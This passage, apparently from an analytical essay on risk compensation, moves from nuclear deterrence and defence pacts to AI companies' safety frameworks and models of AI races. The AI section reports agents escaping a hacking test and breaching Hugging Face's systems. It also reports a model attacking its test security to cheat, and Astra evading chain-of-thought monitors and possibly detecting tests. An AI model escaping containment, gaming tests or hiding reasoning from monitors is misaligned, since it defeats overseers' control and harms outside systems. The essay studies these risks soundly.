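Even the Indian result is less convincing than it looks. Egypt and Israel supply more than half of the artificial India–Pakistan pair, and they signed a peace treaty in 1979, so the comparison may be too peaceful. Bailo and Goldsmith treat the Kashmir insurgency as a case of Pakistani boldness, but they date its start to 1987, three years before they count Pakistan as a nuclear state. Their conflict scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same score for deaths, and they average over five years, so the 1999 war scores higher than the 1971 war, which killed more people.

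### India and Pakistan

The 1999 war between India and Pakistan is the usual example of the paradox. A year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. More than 1,000 people died before the Pakistanis withdrew, but India never sent its army across the line. One reading is that Pakistan dared to send troops because its nuclear weapons protected it from an invasion. Gerchicoff argues instead that the war shows nuclear weapons make states cautious, because it stayed limited. Both could be right, since the paradox predicts more wars but smaller ones.

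To choose between these readings, historians need to know what the leaders were thinking. The historian Francis Gavin told political scientists to look at documents instead of numbers, according to a reply by two political scientists in Good Authority. But Bailo and Goldsmith point out that the available evidence on Kargil cannot decide between two explanations of India's restraint. India's army chief said that India stayed on its side of the line mainly to win international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly found this implausible, given the angry public mood and a coming election, and concluded that India feared nuclear war.

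They also criticize a common use of a remark by Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan. She said that her country saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to war with India, and another scholar quoted this as an admission that the weapons emboldened Pakistan. But a leader can believe that she is protected without acting more dangerously, just as a driver can trust his brakes without speeding up.

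The fighting in May 2025 raised the same questions about India. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, including two deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where it had not attacked since 1971. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft and later sent drones and missiles. On 10 May, India hit at least eleven military sites before the two countries agreed, with American help, to a ceasefire. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil war. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (Clary, 2025) puts the death toll at fewer than 200.

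India and Pakistan probably both relied on nuclear weapons to keep their fighting in May 2025 limited. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) concludes from interviews with 30 experts and former officials and soldiers from the two countries that both sides thought they could control escalation and so took greater risks with conventional weapons. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* gives the same explanation for India's widening attacks. India sent troops across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016, bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and struck much more widely in 2025.

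Many Pakistani experts reject this reading. McClafferty explains that Pakistan threatens nuclear use to stop India from attacking with conventional forces, so it doesn't accept that its nuclear weapons make such attacks safe. Pakistani analysts regard the four days of fighting in 2025 as a success for deterrence because India made no significant military gains. Indian analysts think the fighting proved that India could strike despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. One interviewee called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, since it encourages both sides to accept more risk next time.

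The timing also suggests causes other than the paradox. Both countries had nuclear weapons long before 2016, so gaining them cannot by itself explain why India's strikes have grown heavier since then. India may have become bolder because its earlier attacks had not led to disaster, which would be drift. It also had new ways to attack. According to the Stimson Center, both sides used weapons in 2025 that they did not have in 2019, and neither seems to have flown a piloted aircraft into the other's airspace. Cruise missiles and drones let India hit distant targets without risking a captured pilot. This added protection may be part of why its leaders became more willing to attack.

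The leaders did not treat the nuclear danger as negligible either. India avoided military targets in its first strikes and said so publicly. On the morning of 10 May, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied this about three hours later. The Stimson Center concludes that both sides carefully calibrated their attacks, although each sometimes surprised the other.

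An offset share for India and Pakistan would depend almost entirely on the risk of a nuclear war, which has never happened. Suppose that without nuclear weapons two rivals would fight a major war every 25 years, with 10,000 deaths, or an average of 400 a year, and lose another 100 people a year in border clashes. Nuclear weapons prevent the major wars, which should save 400 lives a year, but deaths in border clashes double to 200. The saving is then 300 lives a year, and the offset share is 0.25 before counting any risk of nuclear war.

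If the extra clashes also add a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that kills ten million people, they cause an average of 200 more deaths a year, and the offset share rises to 0.75. If the added chance is 1 in 20,000, the share is 1.5, and the weapons have made things worse. The decades without a nuclear war are too few to distinguish between chances this small, and nobody can count the major wars that the weapons prevented.

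### Defence pacts

If a powerful ally promises to defend a state, enemies are less likely to attack it, and its leaders may feel free to provoke them. In July 1914, for example, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia whatever the consequences. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia later that month.

Defence pacts do not usually seem to make the protected states more aggressive. In *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?*, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds (2011) examined nearly two centuries of international disputes. They found that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. These are average results, so some allies may still have acted recklessly. Leaders could also have offset some of the added protection in other ways, such as by provoking neighbours without starting the dispute themselves.

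The terms of a pact help explain why some allies are more dangerous than others. In *Constructing International Security*, Brett Benson (2012) distinguishes pacts that promise help only if the ally is attacked from pacts that promise it whoever starts the war. He argues that the second kind can embolden an ally, especially one that wants to change existing borders. A powerful state can guard against this by getting the ally to accept written limits on its use of force. When the United States agreed to defend Taiwan in 1954, the two governments also agreed that Taiwan would not use force without American consent, except in emergency self-defence. The restriction mattered because Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted to reconquer the Chinese mainland.

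Bolder behaviour by a protected state is partly moral hazard. The state may provoke its neighbours because the pact deters them from attacking, which is risk compensation, but also because its ally would bear part of the burden of a war, which is moral hazard. Researchers cannot separate these two motives using records of who started a dispute. Comparing protected states that are equally safe from attack but can expect different amounts of help in a war would help.

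States don't enter pacts at random. A country in danger has more reason to seek an ally, which makes pacts seem to cause more war than they do. A powerful state may also refuse to protect a reckless government, which makes pacts seem to cause less war than they do. Either bias could be as large as the effect researchers are trying to measure.

### Safer warheads and coded locks

Governments could also respond to safer nuclear weapons by keeping more of them ready for use or spreading them more widely. American engineers at first kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until it was needed, so that an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, they began to seal the core inside, which made weapons ready for immediate use, but a crash or fire could now set off the ordinary explosives around the core. They therefore designed the new weapons so that an explosion starting at a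 single point would almost certainly not become a nuclear one.

The military wanted weapons that were ready sooner, and the new design made this less dangerous. As with Chevron's equipment for high-pressure oil wells, the safety feature was part of a plan to do something riskier, not an unexpected gain that someone later decided to offset by taking more risk.

The better evidence for risk compensation concerns coded locks, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft, in some places guarded by a single American sentry. The members doubted that the United States still had proper control of its weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those the United States had yet to send. By the late 1960s,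 the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe.

Without the locks, Congress might have pressed the government to bring some weapons home or at least send fewer, so the locks may have made it easier to keep so many abroad. But the United States had begun sending weapons abroad long before it fitted any locks, to reassure its allies and counter the larger Soviet army. Kennedy's order is good evidence that officials expected to send more weapons, but not that they did so because of the locks.

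The history of alert bombers fits risk compensation less well. During the 1960s, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It stopped in 1968, after one crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered radioactive material over the ice. Much better electrical safety systems entered service from the late 1970s, but the government did not resume the flights. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, it also took its remaining alert bombers off ground alert.

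Sagan's history of American nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), describes a different danger in the Thule crash. The bomber was there to watch an early-warning radar, so that commanders would not mistake a broken communications link for a Soviet attack. If it had crashed into the radar and its bombs had exploded, the accident could itself have looked like a Soviet attack. Like the extra aircraft engine in Sagan's example, the back-up made a new kind of accident possible, even if no one became less careful.

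In 1968 the Pentagon also limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Like the aviation target, which limits accidents per flight hour, these limits allow the total risk to grow with exposure, because they apply to each weapon and each accident. A government that kept twice as many weapons on aircraft could expect about twice as many crashes involving them, even if every weapon met the standard.

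Locks might have a larger effect in a country that keeps its warheads in pieces for fear of theft or unauthorized use. If the locks were reliable, its leaders might decide it was safe to assemble the warheads and send them to bases near the border.

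## Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks and release decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. These frameworks allow something close to risk compensation, because better safeguards let a company release a more dangerous model than it otherwise could. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026. They have also loosened parts of their frameworks, but they mostly cited competition or what they had learned about testing, and did not say that better safeguards had allowed the change.

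### From threshold to permission

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company should add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets two thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind adopted a framework that Anthropic calls broadly similar.

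The companies mostly judge their own compliance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being risky anyway. Outsiders therefore know who is responsible for the trade-off, which they did not know in the case of the battalions in Iraq.

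Whether a release under these rules offsets a safety gain depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose a company's current model causes one unit of expected harm a year, its next model would cause ten, and a new safeguard removes 90 percent of the harm from either. If the company kept the old model, the safeguard would cut harm from 1 to 0.1. If it releases the new model only because it has the safeguard, harm stays at 1 (10 × 0.1), and the offset share is 1. If it would have released the new model anyway, the safeguard cuts harm from 10 to 1, the full 90 percent, and the offset share is 0.

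A framework could even work like Wilde's thermostat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If the company always released the most dangerous model the policy allowed, risk would stay about the same however good its safeguards became. But a company can also stay well below such a limit, as altimeter errors in aviation have stayed well below theirs.

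### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards are meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

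Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but its policy required them in cases of doubt. Without them, the company would have had to hold the model back or find better evidence that it was harmless.

Anthropic had outlined the safeguards in October 2024 because it expected its models to become more capable, so the safeguards didn't necessarily lead it to build a more dangerous model. The plan for stronger models came first, just as Chevron's plan to reach high-pressure oil came before its equipment. A company without a framework might well have released the same model with weaker protection.

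Anthropic also lowered its requirements shortly before the release. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the weights. A post titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for changing a commitment before the launch. Anthropic explained the May change by saying that few employees could steal the weights, and that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. That is reasonable, but the timing also fits a company that had a model ready and one requirement left to meet, and neither explanation involves a safety gain.

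### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access to the model to defend computer systems. Anthropic said its framework had not required this restriction. None of the four capability thresholds in the framework's current version is specifically about hacking.

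Less than three months later, the company released a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic had previously judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, but only to a small number of trusted partners.

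Anthropic restricted access to a model because of the danger, then developed new safeguards and released a model of the same class to the public. This is the best example of risk compensation in the companies' public record. However good the safeguards are, the release can only have increased the chance that a stranger would misuse such a model compared with April, when access was restricted, though the chance is lower than it would have been if the model had been released without them.

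The added risk may still be small. The safeguards block help with hacking but allow office work and ordinary programming, so Anthropic could expand the harmless uses without expanding the dangerous ones as much. Sagan's distinction between making a weapon safer and making it readier for use applies here. How much of the danger returned depends on how often people bypass the safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra

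OpenAI became more cautious in the summer of 2026 after AI agents taking one of its hacking tests escaped from the test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated required about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI gave up speed for safety, much as coal mines did after a disaster in their state.

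The new safeguards then allowed OpenAI to speed up again. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and released it two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security weaknesses.

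OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives figures for the safety gains the company thought it had made. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

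According to the refusal figures, the share of forbidden requests that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, so attackers would have to make nearly five times as many requests to get the same number of answers. But Astra's answers could also do more damage. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Nobody has published an estimate of how much more harm a successful request could cause, so the refusal figures aren't enough to determine whether Astra made hacking more or less dangerous overall.

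OpenAI partly relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a task, and this protection became weaker with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling these notes and less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol. If customers gave Astra twice as many tasks as Sol, the total number of these warnings would be about the same.

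OpenAI's framework barred it from releasing Astra without stronger safeguards, and the summer's delays suggest that the company took this requirement seriously. The safeguards probably made the release possible, or at least brought it forward. But OpenAI built them because Astra was dangerous, rather than building Astra because it already had more safeguards than it needed.

### Why the companies changed their rules

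When a company releases a model under an unchanged framework, it is making a tradeoff it announced in advance. It would be more worrying if good results with safeguards led a company to weaken the framework itself. Companies have published reasons for most of their framework changes, and they attribute those changes to other causes.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Likely driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
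| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests | New knowledge and convenience |
| Anthropic, October 2024: an early threshold for models that could copy themselves no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | Such abilities seemed less dangerous than the company had thought | New knowledge |
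| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The rival would already have changed the risk | Competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few people could steal the weights, and jailbreaks were a likelier danger | New judgement, perhaps the coming release |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no unconditional promise to keep its models' risks acceptable | One company pausing alone could leave the most careless rivals in front | Competition, with new knowledge |
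| OpenAI, August 2026: stricter monitoring and isolation | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | New knowledge, leading to more caution |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause about rivals as part of a wider revision. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, although it had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

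Such clauses make some sense, because holding back a model prevents little extra harm if anyone can already use a rival's similar, unprotected one. But a company could follow this reasoning even if its own safeguards had not improved, so following it is a response to competition rather than risk compensation.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework was the largest retreat. Until then, it had promised to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. It has not promised to pause in other situations, though it can.

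Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of such a requirement, it cited a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND considers "currently not possible". This is almost the reverse of risk compensation, since Anthropic relaxed its promise because safeguards had fallen behind what the promise required. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared most, a careful company pausing while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

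The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, assessed the rewrite in a piece titled *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought a company should be honest about its limits rather than maintain commitments it would not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have helped make its argument about careless rivals true.

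Published reasons are weak evidence of motives. The ASL-3 safeguards had worked for nine months without being too burdensome when Anthropic rewrote its policy, and this success may have made its leaders more comfortable with a looser promise. Only internal records, such as minutes of the board's discussion, could show whether this happened.

Laws may now limit how far companies can cut back their frameworks. California and the European Union have begun to require companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) responded with a separate document explaining how its practices meet these requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices. A duty to publish a framework is much weaker than the requirement, after 1969, that American coal mines have enforceable roof control plans.

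### Drift in AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., September 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same gradual decline that preceded earlier disasters. Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for what happened before the Challenger launch, when repeated breaches of a safety norm came to seem normal because nothing bad had followed.

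Barkett and colleagues find four causes in the histories of the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Pressure to produce puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. People treat a lack of accidents as proof of safety. Information about danger fails to reach decision-makers, and outside overseers lose their independence. Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI companies and compare the companies' power to judge their own models with Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

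This would be drift rather than risk compensation, but the two could combine. A company whose models pass every test in its framework may take the results as proof that they are safe, and scrutinize the next model less. Barkett and colleagues warn that organizations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure.

Their paper describes how this could happen better than it shows that it has. They chose three well-documented disasters, which they accept cannot show how often such drift ends badly. A few details of the AI companies' record do fit their account. Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round of tests in 2024 had finished three days late, and its new policy doubled the permitted interval. The company said the delay had improved the tests, which may well be true, but people who normalize a deviation usually have a sensible reason for it.

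Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored only some of the training runs and tests in which models used tools, concentrating on those it considered most dangerous. This may have resulted from years without a serious accident, or OpenAI may simply have misjudged where the danger lay. After the incident, it paused work and extended the monitoring, so any drift that had occurred could still be corrected.

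*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if the report is right, it does not show that the company thought better safeguards had made the team unnecessary.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some apparent safety gains may not be real. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) simply because they are more capable. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score, based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

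Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well models hold a conversation, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, the correlation was 0.62. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so these two supposed measures of alignment were hardly distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present progress on such measures as an advance in safety.

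If a company counted a higher score of this kind as a safety gain, it would overestimate how much harm would fall, and observers could mistake the shortfall for risk compensation. The same improvement in capability could reduce harm from a model's mistakes but increase harm from criminals who use it.

The companies can fairly reply that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like an answer, while the frameworks depend on safeguards against particular dangers. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the model they protect, so they do not improve automatically when the model does. OpenAI also reported that Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor, an example of safety getting worse as capability rose.

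Even so, capability can affect the newer tests. A model that can solve a task has less reason to cheat, which is presumably why OpenAI used tasks that were extremely hard or impossible. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested, and Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's cheating test is good news, but it would be stronger evidence if the model could not tell a test from real work.

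### Why there is no offset share for AI

Nobody can calculate an offset share for these companies, because nobody has measured how much their safeguards should reduce the risk of catastrophe. No AI catastrophe of the kind the frameworks address has happened, so there is no baseline accident rate. As with deepwater blowouts, a year without one is only weak evidence of safety.

The tests that companies do publish are hard to convert into a risk. Take the finding that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests and Sol 59 percent. If an attacker needs only one answer, can try ten times, and has the same independent chance each time, the chance of success is:

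Sol: 1 − 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

Astra: 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The improvement stops about four fifths of single requests that would have got through, but only about two fifths of attackers with ten tries. A real attacker might do better by learning from each refusal, or worse if OpenAI noticed the attempts and closed the account. Even a correct figure for successful requests would not show how many lead to an attack, or how many people an attack would harm.

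There is also no agreed risk limit to compare a result with. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that governments have never settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, which leaves developers to set their own limits. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry contain no such number, but ask a developer for a "strong argument" that its model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision, objects that the revision set no level of assurance for most safeguards.

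Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military AI, but their complaint applies to the companies' frameworks too. Besides a number, AI companies would need a counterpart to aviation's small height errors, a common and minor failure with a known connection to catastrophe. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it wants to build structured arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, but accepts that new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes this difficult.

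The companies could already publish some of the missing figures. OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If OpenAI reported how many confirmed cases the monitors found, how many tasks the models performed and what share of that work was monitored, outsiders could compare the rate of confirmed cases before and after a new safeguard. They could also see whether the company had used the improvement to give its models more tasks or more access. They could then roughly estimate the offset share for smaller failures that might lead to a catastrophe, though they could not measure the risk of the catastrophe itself.

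## Models and experiments on rival AI developers and states

Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to study how AI developers and rival states respond to safety improvements. In several models, a developer or state offsets an entire safety gain, or more, without misjudging anything, if fear of disaster had been holding it back and it has a lot to gain from going further. Competition usually adds to the danger. A 2026 experiment suggests a much smaller offset, although it was designed to answer a different question.

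### An invented example

Suppose a developer chooses how capable to make its AI system. Call the capability *c* and the developer's safety knowledge *s*, and let the chance of a disaster be *c*/*s*. The system is worth *c* to the developer if all goes well and nothing after a disaster, so the expected payoff is:

*c* × (1 − *c*/*s*)

This is highest when *c* = *s*/2, which makes the chance of disaster one half. If safety knowledge doubles, the developer doubles capability, and the chance is still one half. If it had kept capability the same, the risk would have fallen to a quarter, so the offset share is 1. The developer does this because extra capability always brings it extra benefit and safety knowledge lets it reach more capability at the same risk, not because it is overconfident or careless.

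This changes if capability above 40 brings no benefit. When *s* rises from 60 to 100, the developer raises *c* from 30 to 40, and the risk falls from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of 0.3, an offset share of one half. When *s* rises again to 200, the developer has no reason to raise *c* further, so the risk falls to 0.2 and the offset share is 0.

The essay *Notes on risk compensation* analyses a similar model in which the developer may also value what it has without the AI system. If that is worth 20, the best choice becomes *c* = (*s* − 20)/2. When *s* is 20 or below, the developer releases nothing and there is no risk. As *s* rises above 20, the risk first increases and then falls. The essay compares this with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements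 made each flight much safer.

Now suppose two rivals compete for a fixed prize. Each receives a share in proportion to its capability, and a disaster caused by either one wipes out both. Each then chooses *c* = *s*/3. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9, whatever *s* is. If both halved their capability, they would still split the prize equally and the risk would fall to about 0.31, but a rival that did this alone would lower its own expected payoff.

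| Chance of disaster | *s* = 60 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer, no limit on useful capability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One developer, no benefit above 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, if going without AI is worth 20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two rivals, no benefit above 40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

### The safety-performance tradeoff model

In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a more general model, in which companies compete to develop a powerful technology. Each company faces a safety-performance tradeoff and chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance its resources allow at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if it avoids disaster, and a better chance of beating its rivals.

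A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at the same level of performance. But companies can give up some of that safety for higher performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, explains that competition can lead them to give up the entire safety gain.

A single company can also offset a worrying amount of a safety gain, especially if it is unregulated and outsiders bear much of the harm. Competition usually makes the offset larger. For total risk to end up higher than before the breakthrough, the model also requires that the improvement work at every level of performance and that a particular formula determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers these conditions so restrictive that the result is very unlikely in practice.

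The most useful idea in the model is the performance boundary, the point beyond which extra performance is too expensive to pursue. It plays the same part as the limit of 40 in the invented example. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, in which case they won't respond to a safety improvement by pursuing more performance, and the improvement reduces risk. Companies that have been holding back have room to offset it. Safety research may therefore do the most good among the least careful developers. The model assumes that the research doesn't move the boundary. If the research also helps engineers build more capable systems, even companies at the boundary will offset some of the gain.

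### When states stop waiting

Risk can rise under less unusual conditions if a safety improvement persuades someone to use a technology they would otherwise have avoided. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to deploy a new military technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance a level after every round. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe.

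A disaster lowers both states' utility by 1. Without a disaster, the winner's utility is unchanged and the loser's falls by between 0 and 1, an amount the paper calls enmity. A state would therefore always rather lose than have a disaster, but the greater its enmity, the more risk it will accept.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If the most capable version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state uses it before reaching the safe level. They deploy only the weaker version, and only if the second state catches up. The paper's settings imply a disaster risk of about 4 percent over the whole race.

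Suppose researchers then cut the 21 percent to 16. Both states now deploy their most capable version immediately, and the total risk rises to about 17 percent. Even cutting the 21 percent to 5, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the total slightly above 5 percent. The offset share is undefined here because neither state was using the most capable version, so making it safer could not have prevented any disasters if they had gone on behaving as before.

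Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model, but it makes safety research more likely to backfire. States that are not desperate to win avoid moderately dangerous technology, so a modest safety improvement can lead them to use it, whereas bitter enemies would have used it anyway.

In the model, a moderate gap between rivals can also be more dangerous than a close race. When enmity is high, the state that is behind gambles on crude technology if it has a reasonable chance of winning with it. If that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and total risk falls. A state too far behind to have much chance doesn't gamble.

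These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither state would gain by changing only its own. Real states might fail to coordinate on the least dangerous one. The prospect of a perfectly safe version also gives the states a strong reason to wait, although Stafford and colleagues get largely similar results without that prospect.

### What rivals know about each other

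In that model, each state knows exactly how advanced the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither side's. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its technology works without a disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus enmity to the rival, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

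Much depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent if it is 10. When two states know they are exactly level, the payoffs lead each to choose a safety level of:

2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 1, there is no risk if decisiveness is 2, but an 80 percent chance of disaster if it is 10.

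Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except in very decisive races. Fear of a rival whose progress was unknown mattered in the 1940s. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

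### Cheaper computing and more competitors

Cheap computing power, like a safety improvement, gives developers a choice about how to use spare resources. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. The effect on safety depends on how much harder systems are to make safe as they become more capable. In one version, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If every 1 percent of extra performance reduces safety by 2 percent, doubling the computing power for both cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by about 29 percent. If it reduces safety by only half a percent, the same doubling improves the odds by about 19 percent.

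A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster almost impossible in this model, because that developer can win easily without giving up safety. A smaller subsidy can make matters worse by intensifying the race. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety as well.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that adding firms to a race shifts resources from safety to speed. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would not protect them from a disaster caused by a rival. When there are few developers, giving them more resources can improve safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), which fits Jensen and colleagues' finding about a dominant developer.

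### Models of pacing

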